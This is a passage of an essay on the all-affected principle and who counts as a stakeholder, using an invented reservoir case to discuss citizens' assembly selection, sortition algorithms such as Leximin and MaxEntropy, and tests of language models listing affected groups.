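That is because she accepts that decision-makers should usually consider the interests of the people they affect, even when those people should not make the decision. The authority can keep its power to license the dam and still have to consider the pickers' interests. One exception is hiring, where a committee shouldn't choose a candidate for needing the job most.

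### Weighting a say by the size of the stake

If being affected gives someone a say, being more affected should arguably give them a larger one. Angell and Huseby defend this view for votes. In their example, there are three voters and three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different voter, who favours it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one. If votes are proportional to stakes, and the supporter's stake in each proposal exceeds the opponents' combined stakes, all three pass, and each voter gets their way on the proposal that matters most to them.

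The salience model ranked groups partly by power and did not account for the size of their losses. Weighting by stake would correct that fault, but the same idea has been used to defend giving richer people more votes. Lagerspetz notes that voters in Swedish and Finnish local elections once had between 1 and 100 votes, depending on how much tax they paid. Supporters of such systems argued that public decisions affected property owners more.

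Angell and Huseby answer that a larger sum of money is not necessarily a larger stake. A billionaire's investment may matter less than a site on which a poor community's way of life depends, and a gain in autonomy matters more to people who have little. They admit that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people. They also reject a proposal by Brighouse and Fleurbaey to give extra weight to people who have less than justice entitles them to. The proposal would help the pickers, but it could give a barely affected person more weight than someone whose whole future was at stake. It would also make the weighting depend on one disputed theory of justice.

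Lagerspetz objects more generally that any such scheme needs agreement on the issues, the interests, the size of the effects and a fair way to balance them. These are what people mostly argue about in politics.

### Does being affected ground anything?

In *Why the All-Affected Principle Is Groundless*, Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2021) ask why being affected by a decision should give someone a right to help make it. They argue that three reasons from the literature (protecting interests, self-government and welfare) all fail. They then consider two reasons of their own, equal relations and fairness, and find those deficient too.

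The familiar reasons could run into trouble. One vote among several hundred thousand does little to protect a picker's wages, and a good court might protect them better. A picker who is always outvoted hardly governs herself. As for welfare, Arrhenius pointed out in his earlier draft that excluding some people could raise total happiness if the others gained more than the excluded lost. Miklosi's *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* (2012) argues that appeals to the principle leave unclear what is supposed to be wrong with being affected.

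Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen conclude that we should withhold belief in the principle, look for a justification nobody has yet found, or both. A defender could reply that a principle may be supported by its fit with our firm judgements about cases, as Arrhenius proposes, even without a deeper reason. That seems fair, but our judgements about Nozick's suitors and the hiring committee are also firm, and they count against the principle.

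Lagerspetz retreats to the weaker claim that being significantly affected usually gives a person a right to be heard, which may mean a right to be informed, to object or to appeal. On this view, equal votes need further justification. The weaker claim is enough to support a stakeholder list. The list may not even need it, because an authority deciding whether the reservoir is worth building has to find out who would lose by it, whether or not those people have a right to take part.

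### Who has a say over AI?

The boundary problem also arises for decisions about AI systems themselves. *The Right to AI* (2025) starts from the idea that decisions affecting the public should include input from those they affect. AI systems shape access to loans, recommend political content and influence university admissions, so the paper concludes that citizens must have a right to deliberate on the use of data, the objectives of algorithms and the means of redress. But some of those affected aren't citizens, such as a foreign applicant whom an admissions system rejects. Excluding her would require a different principle, such as affinity.

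*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats collective control of AI as a problem of social choice, the formal study of how groups combine their members' preferences. It argues that the public should not only supply data but also have input into infrastructure, objectives and design choices. These decisions affect different groups, so more than one boundary has to be drawn. A new data centre affects its neighbours, while the objective of a credit-scoring model affects people who apply for loans, perhaps in another country. Koenig-Archibugi's point about upstream decisions also applies. If a developer's choice of objective limits what a bank can later do with the model, borrowers have a stake in that choice long before they apply for a loan. Whether an AI system could itself be affected is a separate question.

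### The argument for letting AI identify the affected

The all-affected principle seems to offer a strong case for delegation. It replaces a manager's impression of who matters with a question about consequences, which sounds like a job for a good forecaster. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The people affected by a decision should have a say in it.
2. Who is affected is a factual question.
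3. AI can forecast the effects of decisions better than people can.
4. So AI should identify the affected.

Premise 1 is disputed, as the marriage and hiring cases show, but the argument can still work if Lagerspetz's right to be heard replaces it. The authority would then use a stakeholder list to identify the people it should hear.

Premise 3 will probably become true of some effects sooner than others. The river's flow in a dry August depends on rainfall, geology and how the company runs the dam, and there are measurements of all three. What a picker will earn after the orchards have gone depends on things the authority has no records of. Angell and Huseby concede that an official body might find it very difficult to collect data on how much each person is affected, and that doing so might intrude on people's privacy. AI could reduce the work of collecting the data, but it couldn't make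 the collection less intrusive. Still, suppose that an AI system forecasts every effect of the reservoir perfectly.

Premise 2 would still be false. Arrhenius says that identifying the affected is a matter of evidence and argument rather than of voting, but part of that argument is moral. He writes that we need an index of which effects are significant enough to earn a say, and that we must build it by consulting our considered judgements. Tännsjö calls the principle vague and "probably evaluative". Even a perfect forecast leaves at least four choices open: which interests count, what to compare the outcome with, how large an effect must be, and how far ahead to look.

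**Which interests count.** Some villagers may dislike the pickers and be pleased to see them go. A survey could measure that pleasure accurately, but most people would deny that it gives the villagers a stake. Angell and Huseby assume that any reasonable version of the all-affected principle must filter out offensive interests. Bengtson (2021), in *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry*, asks whether a benefit grounds a say in the same way as a harm. Lagerspetz thinks it clear that only harms can ground a say. If so, farmers who would gain irrigation have no claim on that account, and a large part of the case for the reservoir goes unrepresented.

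Who counts as affected depends on the baseline used for comparison. David Miller, a critic of the all-affected principle, assumes that a decision affects people when it leaves them better or worse off than before, so refusing the licence affects nobody on the day of the refusal. Arrhenius compares the options with one another, so the refusal affects a farmer who misses out on irrigation. People can also dispute what counts as "before" if the climate is getting drier. The company may compare the reservoir with a future shortage, while the villagers may compare it with the river they have now.

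A forecast of whom a project will affect leaves out most future residents if it stops after ten years. Extending it to three centuries raises a puzzle from population ethics. A large public project changes where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so it also changes who is born. Tännsjö argues that people several generations away who owe their existence to our decision cannot be worse off because of it, since without it they would never have lived. He therefore denies that we affect them in the ordinary sense, although he thinks that ruining their world could still be wrong. Others will say that the ordinary sense of "affect" is too narrow, and even a perfect forecast would not settle that disagreement.

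**The threshold.** The table below shows invented figures for a forecast the AI system might produce. It leaves out the water company, which is an obvious stakeholder because it applied for the licence.

| Group | Households | Yearly change per household | Listed at £1,000? | Listed at £1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers who lose fields | 12 | −£30,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Farmers who gain irrigation | 40 | +£6,000 | Yes | Yes |
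| Seasonal workers | 200 | −£3,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Downstream villagers | 900 | −£150 | No | Yes |
| Ratepayers | 400,000 | −£4 | No | Yes |
| Future residents | Unknown | Outside a ten-year forecast | No | No |
| Wildlife | None | Not measured in money | No | No |

At a threshold of £1,000 a year, the list contains 252 households. Lowering the threshold to £1 expands the list to more than 400,000 households and adds the villagers. The valley and the accuracy of the forecast are the same in both cases.

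Neither threshold is obviously right. The higher one excludes the ratepayers, who together lose £1.6 million a year, more than all the other losing groups combined. The lower one includes them but gives the officer so many people to consult that the pickers could easily be overlooked. Weighting by stake would avoid a sharp cut-off, but if the officer measured stakes in pounds, the ratepayers would outweigh the pickers by £1.6 million to £600,000. Measuring stakes as a share of income would favour the pickers. Any threshold in pounds, however low, would also exclude otters.

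Without premise 2, the conclusion does not follow. A system told to "identify the affected" has to make all four choices itself or take them from its training, and being good at forecasting does not qualify it to make them. Premise 1 is also a reason to reject the conclusion. Whoever sets the threshold affects the people just below it, so if affected people deserve a hearing, the villagers deserve one on whether £150 a year is enough to count.

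The claim that AI could also make the moral choices better requires a separate argument, with a premise about moral judgement instead of forecasting. Valentini's examples suggest that this argument would succeed in some cases and fail in others. A lecturer sets the exam for a course largely because this tends to produce good exams, so a better examiner would have some claim to the job. But a man giving his own money to charity may choose which one, even if somebody else would choose more wisely. A public authority's stakeholder list partly resembles both cases, because accuracy matters, but so does the ability of the people left out to demand reasons from someone who must answer to them.

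If people choose the interests, baseline, threshold and time span, and state them openly, an AI system that forecasts well can still work out who meets those conditions. It can also run the forecast under several sets of conditions and report which groups qualify under some sets but not others. The officer would then see that the villagers' inclusion depends entirely on a figure somebody picked, and could be asked to defend that figure.

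## How citizens' assemblies choose their members

Robert Dahl, who gave the all-affected principle its modern form, also proposed using a lottery to pick a small body of citizens to stand in for everyone else. He later suggested about a thousand members, who would spend perhaps a year on one issue. Public bodies now run many smaller versions, which researchers call mini-publics, and a citizens' assembly is the most elaborate kind. A lottery lets organisers fill the seats without first listing the groups that have a stake in the question, but someone still has to decide whom the lottery covers and which traits the panel must match. People also drop out at every stage for reasons other than chance.

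### The population and the list

Organisers, or the authority that hires them, start by deciding who is eligible. Climate Assembly UK, a national assembly held in 2020, was open to residents aged 16 and over. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) describes a panel on energy use in Manchester that took only people living within 90 minutes' travel of the city centre, so that they could meet in person. Some organisers admit all residents and others only people with the right to vote. If the regional authority held an assembly on the reservoir, a voters-only rule would exclude pickers who come from abroad, and a residents-only rule might exclude the other pickers. Someone has to choose these rules before the lottery, so the lottery cannot solve the boundary problem.

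The organisers then need a list to draw from. German municipalities keep resident registers, so organisers there first sample municipalities and then people within them, as *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) explains. The UK and the US have no population register. British organisers usually write to randomly chosen addresses instead. If they let only one person per household accept, people in large households have a smaller chance of a seat.

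Every list has gaps, and Spada and Peixoto (2025) note in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* that even official records may lack immigrants, homeless people, residents of informal settlements and people who don't vote. The fruit pickers have no registered address, so they have no chance of getting a letter. The assembly's organisers inherited this omission from whoever compiled the address file, probably years earlier and for some unrelated purpose such as delivering post.

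Organisers can reduce this problem by choosing areas at random and sending people to knock on doors there. A global citizens' assembly used satellite images to spread its invitations. In the valley, canvassers might find the pickers in their caravans at harvest time, but would miss them in January.

### Who accepts the invitation

Climate Assembly UK sent letters to 30,000 households, which reached about 60,000 eligible people. Of these, 1,715 volunteered, or 2.9 per cent, according to Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*. ("Sortition" means choosing people by lot.) That rate is fairly typical. Spada and Peixoto found a median acceptance rate of 4 per cent among the 343 mini-publics with usable data in a database kept by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In 90 per cent of those cases, the rate was below 11 per cent.

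These figures are rough because about half the cases in the database have no acceptance rate and organisers count acceptances differently. The UK's Citizens' Assembly on Brexit contacted 5,000 people in 2017. Of these, 2,742 expressed interest in principle and 1,155 agreed to enter the pool, so its acceptance rate could be 55 or 23 per cent. Still, no plausible way of counting would raise a typical rate of 4 per cent above half.

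A low rate does no harm if people refuse for reasons unrelated to what they would have said. To find out why they refuse, Jacquet (2017), in *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics*, interviewed 34 people who had turned down one of three Belgian mini-publics, each with an acceptance rate of about 3 per cent. Jacquet identified six reasons:

- They put their private lives first.
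- They felt unable to contribute to politics.
- They avoided public meetings.
- They had other commitments on the dates.
- They felt alienated from politics.
- They expected the mini-public to have no effect.

Interviews like these show the range of reasons but not how common each one is. The three mini-publics paid for travel and food and arranged childcare, but they didn't pay participants a fee. A fee might have helped people who would lose a day's wages. It would do less for people who dread speaking in public, or for a villager who is sure the authority will build the dam whatever the assembly recommends. If many opponents of the reservoir think like that villager, the volunteers will be more supportive of the project than the region's residents are.

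Organisers who struggle to find participants may also resort to other methods. For one of the Belgian events, the G100, local volunteers called 115 randomly drawn phone numbers. Three of the 47 participants were recruited this way, and the other 44 came through friends, family and advertising. Ballangé (2025) writes in *Addressing Self-Exclusion in Upscaled Mini-Publics* that moving to a regional or transnational scale often amplifies inequalities of education, gender and social background, especially when the topic is complex or unfamiliar.

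More people drop out after being selected. Germann, in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, reports that 70 per cent of those selected for Belgium's national G1000 turned up, as did 63 per cent in British Columbia and 52 per cent in a Dutch assembly. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) offers a mathematical method for minimising how far the final panel is likely to stray from its intended make-up after dropouts. The Manchester panel lost seven members over its long run, and its organisers replaced them through market-research recruitment aimed at the particular gaps, rather than by lottery.

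### What the second draw can correct

Because volunteers differ from the population, most organisers hold two random draws. They first draw the people to invite, then draw the panel from those who accept, using quotas such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40.

The Swiss citizens' assembly of 2025 shows how far a second draw can correct imbalances among the people who register. The University of Zurich's *Composition* compares the assembly's members with the resident population and with the 2,004 people who registered. Most registrants were men, and people with more education and people who vote often were over-represented. The second draw corrected the gender imbalance and largely corrected the other two, but people who left education after compulsory schooling and people who seldom vote remained slightly under-represented. The organisers also balanced political orientation, because a panel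 that matches the population's demographics may still lack a wide range of opinions.

The second draw could select only from people who had volunteered by registering. It could give more seats to those who seldom vote, but they may be quite unlike the non-voters who threw the letter away, and a quota on voting frequency does not distinguish between the two groups.

Small panels limit what quotas can do. The median mini-public in the OECD data has 40 participants, and three quarters have fewer than 78. Spada and Peixoto calculate how large a panel must be to include every combination of five traits. If age, income, education and location each have five equally large categories and gender has two, there are 5⁴ × 2 = 1,250 combinations, so a panel needs at least 1,250 members to include one person from each. If ethnicity replaces one of the five-category traits, and a minority makes up a tenth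 of the population, a proportional panel needs 5³ × 10 × 2 = 2,500 members to include one person from each combination within that minority.

Few organisers set quotas for combinations of characteristics, such as being both young and a woman. They usually set separate quotas for women and for young people, and a panel can meet both with hardly any young women.

A random draw can also leave out small groups entirely. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the population and organisers draw 40 people at random, the chance that none of them belongs to the group is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 per cent. With Dahl's thousand members, the chance would be about 1 in 23,000. Organisers could use a quota to reserve a seat for the group, but only if somebody had thought of the group beforehand.

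The choice of quotas therefore matters a great deal, and the selection software cannot make that choice. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, asked people in the UK which of two invented candidates would better represent them. For a general assembly, sharing the candidate's political party mattered most. For a climate assembly, party also mattered most when the profiles included both party and concern about climate change. When the profiles omitted party, shared concern about climate change mattered most. Most demographic traits mattered less.

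Kalayci and colleagues then tested whether quotas on some traits also balance a trait that organisers leave out. They treated 1,151 respondents as a pool of volunteers and drew 250 panels of 40 under each of four rules. For each panel, they measured how far its distribution of climate concern differed from the pool's. The table converts their averages into the number of seats that would have to go to different people for the panel to match the pool.

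| Rule for drawing the panel | Seats out of 40 that would have to change |
|---|---|
| No quotas | 3.8 |
| Quotas on seven demographic traits | 3.8 |
| The same, plus party | 3.6 |
| The same, plus party and climate concern | 1.4 |

Party and climate concern are moderately correlated, so this test favoured using party as a proxy for concern, but party still barely helped. An assembly on the reservoir could likewise match the region on age, gender, education and party and still include nobody who depends on the river in summer. The Manchester project's organisers note that few assemblies have used even political views as a selection criterion, which has led to political imbalance.

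### Algorithms for drawing the panel

Many different panels may satisfy the quotas, and software has to choose one. Older programs filled the seats one at a time with people who fitted the remaining quotas. This usually produced a valid panel but did not control each person's chance of being on it. When Flanigan and colleagues simulated one such program on a population modelled on Climate Assembly UK, some people had less than half the chance that an ideal lottery would have given them.

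Their own method tries to correct for self-selection, the skew that arises because some kinds of people accept invitations more often than others. Suppose 2 per cent of one kind of person accept and 8 per cent of another kind do. If the software gives each volunteer of the first kind four times the chance of a seat, the differences cancel out, and everyone who might get a letter has the same overall chance. In general, the software gives volunteer *i* a weight of 1/*qᵢ*, where *qᵢ* is the probability that this person would accept an invitation. For a panel of *k* people, the volunteer's chance of a seat is *k*/*qᵢ* divided by the sum of all the volunteers' weights.

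Organisers can't observe these probabilities, and they know almost nothing about the people who ignored the letter. Flanigan and colleagues estimated them by comparing the volunteers with 1,915 respondents to a general social survey. People who were highly educated, older or urban were more likely to accept. The type of person in the pool least likely to accept had an estimated 0.78 per cent chance of doing so, so the software would give a volunteer of that type a large weight.

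The method assumes that everybody's chance of accepting is above zero. If somebody would never accept, 1/*q* is undefined, and the pool contains no such person to receive the weight. The software can give extra weight to a volunteer of the same age, education and region, but this helps only if the two people have similar views, and they already differ in their willingness to take part. Flanigan and colleagues accept that no selection method can guarantee anything to people who never participate. Their method can, they point out, partly make up for a group getting too few invitations, but it cannot help the pickers, who get none.

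Groups whose members are very unlikely to volunteer can also end up underrepresented. On a panel that mirrored the UK population, people "not at all concerned" about climate change would have had 6.5 of Climate Assembly UK's 110 seats, but only four of them volunteered, so the selection software could not have given the group its full share. To fill that share, the organisers would have had to send many more letters.

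The algorithms that organisers now widely use try instead to make the volunteers' chances as equal as the quotas allow, without estimating who stayed away. One of them, Leximin, raises the lowest chance as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) explains that this gives volunteers a reason to lie, because Leximin raises low chances without limiting high ones. If the pool is short of young men without qualifications, a young graduate who hides his degree could guarantee himself a seat. An alternative, Minimax, keeps the highest chance as low as possible, which removes most of the reward for lying, but it often gives many honest volunteers no chance of selection.

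Baharav and Flanigan propose a compromise called Goldilocks. In its basic form, it looks for the set of chances that makes this sum as small as possible:

highest chance ÷ average chance + average chance ÷ lowest chance

Goldilocks uses a formula with one term that increases when someone's chance of selection is very high and another that increases when someone's chance is very low. On data from real assemblies, it achieved a lowest chance close to Leximin's and a highest chance close to Minimax's at the same time.

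Organisers also want to show the public that they haven't chosen the members themselves. They can publish an anonymised list of valid panels, typically 1,000, and draw one in a live lottery. A volunteer who appears on 40 of the 1,000 panels can work out, without understanding the software, that she has a 4 per cent chance of being selected.

De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) describe the newest method in *Maximally Random Sortition*. Programs such as Leximin draw from only a small fraction of the valid panels, so some volunteers may nearly always appear together. The new algorithm, MaxEntropy, gives every valid panel the same chance. The result is the same as if organisers drew 40 names at random, checked the quotas, and started again until a panel met them all. Doing that would take far too long, so the software counts how many valid panels remain after each possible choice and uses the counts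 to select people in turn. It handles any quotas it can't fit into the count by drawing and checking repeatedly. With a 20-minute limit, it produced a panel for 78 of 86 real lotteries.

The table compares it with three older methods. The first two columns of figures are averages over 47 lotteries, and the last is over 39. "Inequality" is the Gini coefficient, which is zero when all volunteers have the same chance of being chosen. "Variety" is a scaled count of the different combinations of traits on a panel.

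| Method | Lowest chance of any volunteer | Inequality | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older seat-by-seat program | 2.1% | 0.505 | 0.908 |
| Leximin | 8.0% | 0.441 | 0.823 |
| Goldilocks | 7.7% | 0.443 | 0.830 |
| MaxEntropy | 3.4% | 0.478 | 0.914 |

MaxEntropy produces more varied panels, but the volunteers it is least likely to choose have less than half the chance that Leximin would give them. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that it resists lying as well as any method can, under certain assumptions about the pool. It is harder to make transparent, because with 1,000 volunteers, organisers would have to list 10,000 panels to be 99 per cent sure that nobody's published chance was off by more than 2.5 percentage points. That is a wide margin when the average chance of a place on a panel of 40 is 4 per cent. A second version aims for Leximin's chances and keeps almost all of the added variety, but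 it finished running on only 48 of the 86 lotteries.

De Azevedo and Gölz also tested what happens to traits that organisers overlook. They deleted one category of quotas at a time, such as age, and checked how often each method would satisfy the deleted quotas by chance. For many categories, Leximin's usual software had no chance of doing so, whereas MaxEntropy always has some chance if a suitable panel exists. Spreading the lottery over all valid panels therefore gives overlooked traits some protection, but the chance can be tiny. Kalayci and colleagues also found that demographic and party quotas did not consistently improve the representation of climate concern when they varied the selection procedure, so organisers who care about a trait still have to include it in the quotas.

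### How defenders reply

Kyle Redman, who designs and runs mini-publics, responds to many of these criticisms in letters exchanged with two of the critics (Redman, Spada and Peixoto, *How representative is it really?*). On panel size, Redman answers that the usual margin of error assumes a close vote, while many mini-publics adopt a proposal only if 80 per cent of members support it. If 60 per cent of the population favours a policy, the share in a random panel of 40 will usually fall between 45 and 75 per cent, so a bare majority on the panel is weak evidence of what the population thinks. A majority of 80 per cent is much less likely to be due to chance in who was selected.

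That answer would be good for a survey, but panel members are supposed to change their minds as they listen to one another, so the result depends on which arguments they hear. If no member knows that the reservoir would end the orchard work, the panel could approve the project with 90 per cent of the vote, even though one informed speaker might have changed the result. Spada and Peixoto add that a high threshold favours the status quo because a minority can block any change.

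Redman agrees that low acceptance rates are a problem and suggests better pay. One Australian proposal offered members A$3,000 for eight weekend meetings. Redman also expects more people to accept once they see governments act on assemblies' advice, and cites Ireland, where rates have exceeded 10 per cent. Spada and Peixoto think this is too optimistic. In the OECD data, two Irish assemblies had rates of 10 and 7.5 per cent, while Georgia and Bologna, which had practically no earlier assemblies to build trust, reached 44 and 17.5 per cent. Even compulsory service may not be enough, since American juries still over-represent white, older and more educated people.

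Redman makes the more modest claim that mini-publics are "broadly representative – just not statistically representative", and more so than traditional consultation. Spada and Peixoto agree that a typical mini-public is more diverse than an open meeting, but they suspect that much of the difference comes from spending more on recruitment. The only study they know of that compared random and open invitations in otherwise similar processes found little difference in inclusiveness. One study can't settle the matter, and an authority whose open meetings attract the same few people has reason to try a lottery, but it has less reason to claim that the resulting panel speaks for the region.

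Overstating the claim could also backfire. Germann asked 1,308 Irish residents to judge a hypothetical decision on a basic income that went against their wishes. They considered the process fairer if a mini-public that mirrored the population had taken part. When the mini-public had 5 percentage points too many graduates, this gain in perceived fairness fell by roughly half, and larger skews could eliminate it. Germann told the respondents the exact skew, which voters seldom learn about a real assembly.

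Many theorists of deliberation would say that exact proportions matter less than including every viewpoint. This is a reasonable defence of a panel with slightly too many graduates. But if they are right, leaving out a group entirely is more serious, because a missing viewpoint is then the main way an assembly can fail.

Spada and Peixoto would keep mini-publics but justify them differently, as a way to repair known failures of inclusion and to stop organised groups from taking over. An earlier planning process in Vancouver had failed to attract renters, so the organisers of a 2014 assembly reserved places for them. This remedy depends on somebody having noticed that renters were missing. The risk from organised groups was clear when the Obama White House let the public submit questions online and vote on them. After a campaign by a lobby group, seven of the ten most popular questions about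 the budget concerned legalising marijuana. A lottery makes this harder because a lobby group can't easily get its supporters drawn.

### Comparing a lottery with a stakeholder list

A lottery can select people whom nobody thought to list as stakeholders. Suppose one resident of the region needs a reliable water supply for home dialysis. Even if no official or AI model thinks to list home dialysis patients, she could still be drawn as an ordinary resident and explain to the other members what a shortage would mean for her. A lottery could therefore serve as a check on stakeholder lists that AI systems draft.

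However, a lottery gives groups seats in proportion to their size, not their stake. The pickers make up about 200 of the region's 400,000 households. Even if the organisers had the pickers' addresses and pickers accepted invitations as often as everyone else, a panel of 40 would have no picker about 98 per cent of the time. Nearly every seat would go to ratepayers who stand to lose £4 a year, and none could go to future residents or otters. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) shows how a permanent assembly could give small groups seats over a series of panels, though not on each one. That would help with recurring questions, but the authority will decide only once whether to flood the valley. The organisers could reserve two seats for pickers, but they would then be naming stakeholders, which the lottery was supposed to make unnecessary.

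Assemblies partly make up for this by hearing from experts, advocates and community groups, and Redman counts these speakers as part of how an assembly represents the public. But the organisers usually invite the first speakers, so they still need a stakeholder list. Redman also favours letting members request other speakers. A member who once worked in an orchard might ask to hear from the pickers if the organisers had forgotten them.

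## Which groups AI systems leave out

An omission error leaves a group with a valid claim off the list of stakeholders. These errors are more likely to affect groups that the authority never hears from than obvious stakeholders, such as a water company in a decision about its own reservoir. Groups stay silent for different reasons, and what an officer can do depends on the reason.

A voiceless group cannot speak for itself in the process. Future residents of the valley don't exist yet, otters can't take part in a consultation, and the fruit pickers may not hear of the reservoir until construction begins. Members of a diffuse group can speak, but each has too little at stake to bother. For example, all ratepayers get a consultation notice with their water bill, but hardly any will write to the authority.

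### Why 400,000 ratepayers stay quiet

The economist Mancur Olson explained this kind of silence in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that large groups usually don't band together to pursue a common interest, even when every member would gain, because each member can enjoy the result without helping to bring it about. Many earlier writers had assumed that such groups would organize.

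The table uses the invented figures for the valley and assumes that £10,000 would hire a lawyer and a hydrologist who were certain to persuade the authority. It shows how many households would have to share that cost for their combined first-year stake to cover it.

| Group | Yearly stake per household | Stake of the whole group | Households needed to cover £10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers who lose fields | £30,000 | £360,000 | 1 |
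| Farmers who gain irrigation | £6,000 | £240,000 | 2 |
| Seasonal workers | £3,000 | £600,000 | 4 |
| Downstream villagers | £150 | £135,000 | 67 |
| Ratepayers | £4 | £1,600,000 | 2,500 |

One farmer who stands to lose fields would gladly pay for the whole campaign, and the other eleven would benefit without paying. The ratepayers have the largest total stake, 160 times the cost. If they all shared the bill, each would pay 2.5p. But one person's 2.5p doesn't affect whether the campaign goes ahead, and anyone who doesn't pay still gets the lower water bill if the others do. Just reading the consultation document would take more than £4 worth of most people's time. So each ratepayer leaves it to the rest, and the campaign never starts.

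Olson saw some ways to get people to contribute to a common cause. An organisation can offer benefits to contributors only, as a union does when it insures its members. Social pressure also works in small groups, so 67 village households who meet at the school gate are more likely to organise than 2,500 strangers. Critics reply that people do more for common causes than Olson's theory predicts, since millions vote and give to conservation charities. Many of them act from duty or enjoyment, but few people feel a duty to act over £4 on a water bill.

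By Olson's arithmetic the pickers should organise easily, because four households would be enough, so their silence must have another cause. Nobody has told them about the reservoir, they are away for most of the year, and four families living in caravans probably can't find £10,000 in advance. An officer can help the ratepayers by asking a consumer watchdog to speak for them, but would have to find the pickers before helping them.

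### Can a river be a stakeholder?

Leaving out the otters is an error only if they should count as stakeholders. The argument for including them is that the reservoir would destroy part of their habitat, and that their inability to complain doesn't make the loss smaller. The legal scholar Christopher Stone pointed out in *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972) that infants and companies can't speak in court either, and that the law lets other people speak for them. New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 and gave it two guardians, one nominated by the river's Māori tribes and one by the government. A Welsh law of 2015 created a commissioner to speak for future generations.

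Robert Phillips and Joel Reichart argued the opposite in *The Environment as a Stakeholder?* (2000). They held that a company's special duties to its stakeholders come from fairness among people who accept the benefits of a joint enterprise. A river does not accept benefits or agree to anything, so it cannot be a party to such an arrangement. The company may still have other moral duties concerning the river, and human stakeholders who care about it can argue on its behalf.

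This reasoning suits a business better than a public authority. Future residents haven't joined any enterprise with today's officials either, but most people would want the authority to consider whether it was leaving those residents short of water. Tännsjö's doubt about whether we can harm people who owe their existence to our decisions applies more strongly to distant generations than to the next one, since some of the valley's future residents are already at primary school.

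A practical objection, which is harder to answer, is that rival groups could claim to represent the same wildlife. An angling club and an otter charity could both claim to speak for the river, although otters eat the anglers' fish, and there is no way to consult the river about which of them is right. Whoever gets the role gains influence over the decision. This is a reason to be careful about appointing spokespeople, but it doesn't justify leaving wildlife off the list, because listing the otters commits the authority only to finding out what would happen to them. An authority that reserves the word "stakeholder" for people could put those findings under another heading, as long as the decision-makers read them.

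### Scoring a stakeholder list

Researchers usually score a list by comparing it with a reference list. Precision is the share of the named groups that appear on the reference list. Recall is the share of the reference groups that the draft names. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference list for the reservoir contains eight groups: the water company, both sets of farmers, the villagers, the ratepayers, the pickers, the future residents and the wildlife. Draft A includes the first five and a national newspaper. Draft B includes all eight and twelve others with no real stake, such as an airport in the next region.

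| | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Groups named | 6 | 20 |
| Reference groups found | 5 | 8 |
| Reference groups missed | 3 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Recall | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

Draft A has the higher F1 score even though it omits the pickers, the future residents and the wildlife. For a stakeholder list, that ranking should be reversed, because an officer can cross out twelve unnecessary names in a few minutes but can't tell from Draft A that the pickers are missing.

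*ReqSeek* (2026), a paper on finding software requirements in documents, cites the view of a researcher named Berry that the right balance depends on the task. When the aim is to find as many relevant items as possible, recall should count for more. (*ReqSeek* itself builds clean datasets, so it favours precision.) A more general score, Fβ, lets researchers choose the balance:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

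Setting β to 1 gives F1, and a higher β gives more weight to recall. With β = 2, Draft A scores 0.66 and Draft B scores 0.77, so the order reverses. Recall alone would be a poor measure, because a list naming everyone on Earth would have perfect recall. None of these scores reflects how much a missing group stood to lose.

### What the tests found

*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* tests whether models can tell whom a policy affects. Its dataset, PolicyCast, draws on 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses of such policies. In one test, a model read a policy's title and summary, cut to 900 characters, and chose the affected groups from a list of 12 broad categories, such as "model developers" and "compute supply". The table gives the results for 644 records. The precision figures are not in the paper but follow from the other two columns.

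| Model | F1 | Recall | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with earlier policies | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-72B with earlier policies | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.10 | Not recorded | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.62 | Not recorded | – |

Qwen2.5-72B missed only a tenth of the affected categories, but it did so by naming many, as Draft B did. It must have named roughly seven of the twelve categories per policy, while the reference labels marked about two on average.

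In the rows marked "with earlier policies", the software also retrieved the 15 most similar past policies and told the model which categories they had mostly affected. This raised F1 slightly for both models but cut recall by more than ten percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B missed 21 of every 100 affected categories, up from 10. A developer who judged the change by F1 would adopt it and leave out about twice as many groups. Precedents may well have this effect elsewhere, because they will rarely include groups that earlier decisions seldom affected or earlier analysts seldom noticed.

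A much smaller model achieved the best F1, 0.62, after the researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further on examples of the task). They adjusted only about half a per cent of its parameters, using 631 earlier records. The recall figure is missing, and it matters more to an authority than the F1. An F1 of 0.62 is compatible with any recall from about 0.45 upwards, so the model could have missed over half of the affected categories. It was also trained on labels much like those used to score it, so it may have picked up the labellers' habits.

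The menu of twelve categories made omissions less likely than they would be in an office, where an officer might ask an AI model "Who are the stakeholders?" without naming any categories. With the menu, a model could omit a listed category only by wrongly rejecting it. But no model could list a group that fit none of the twelve.

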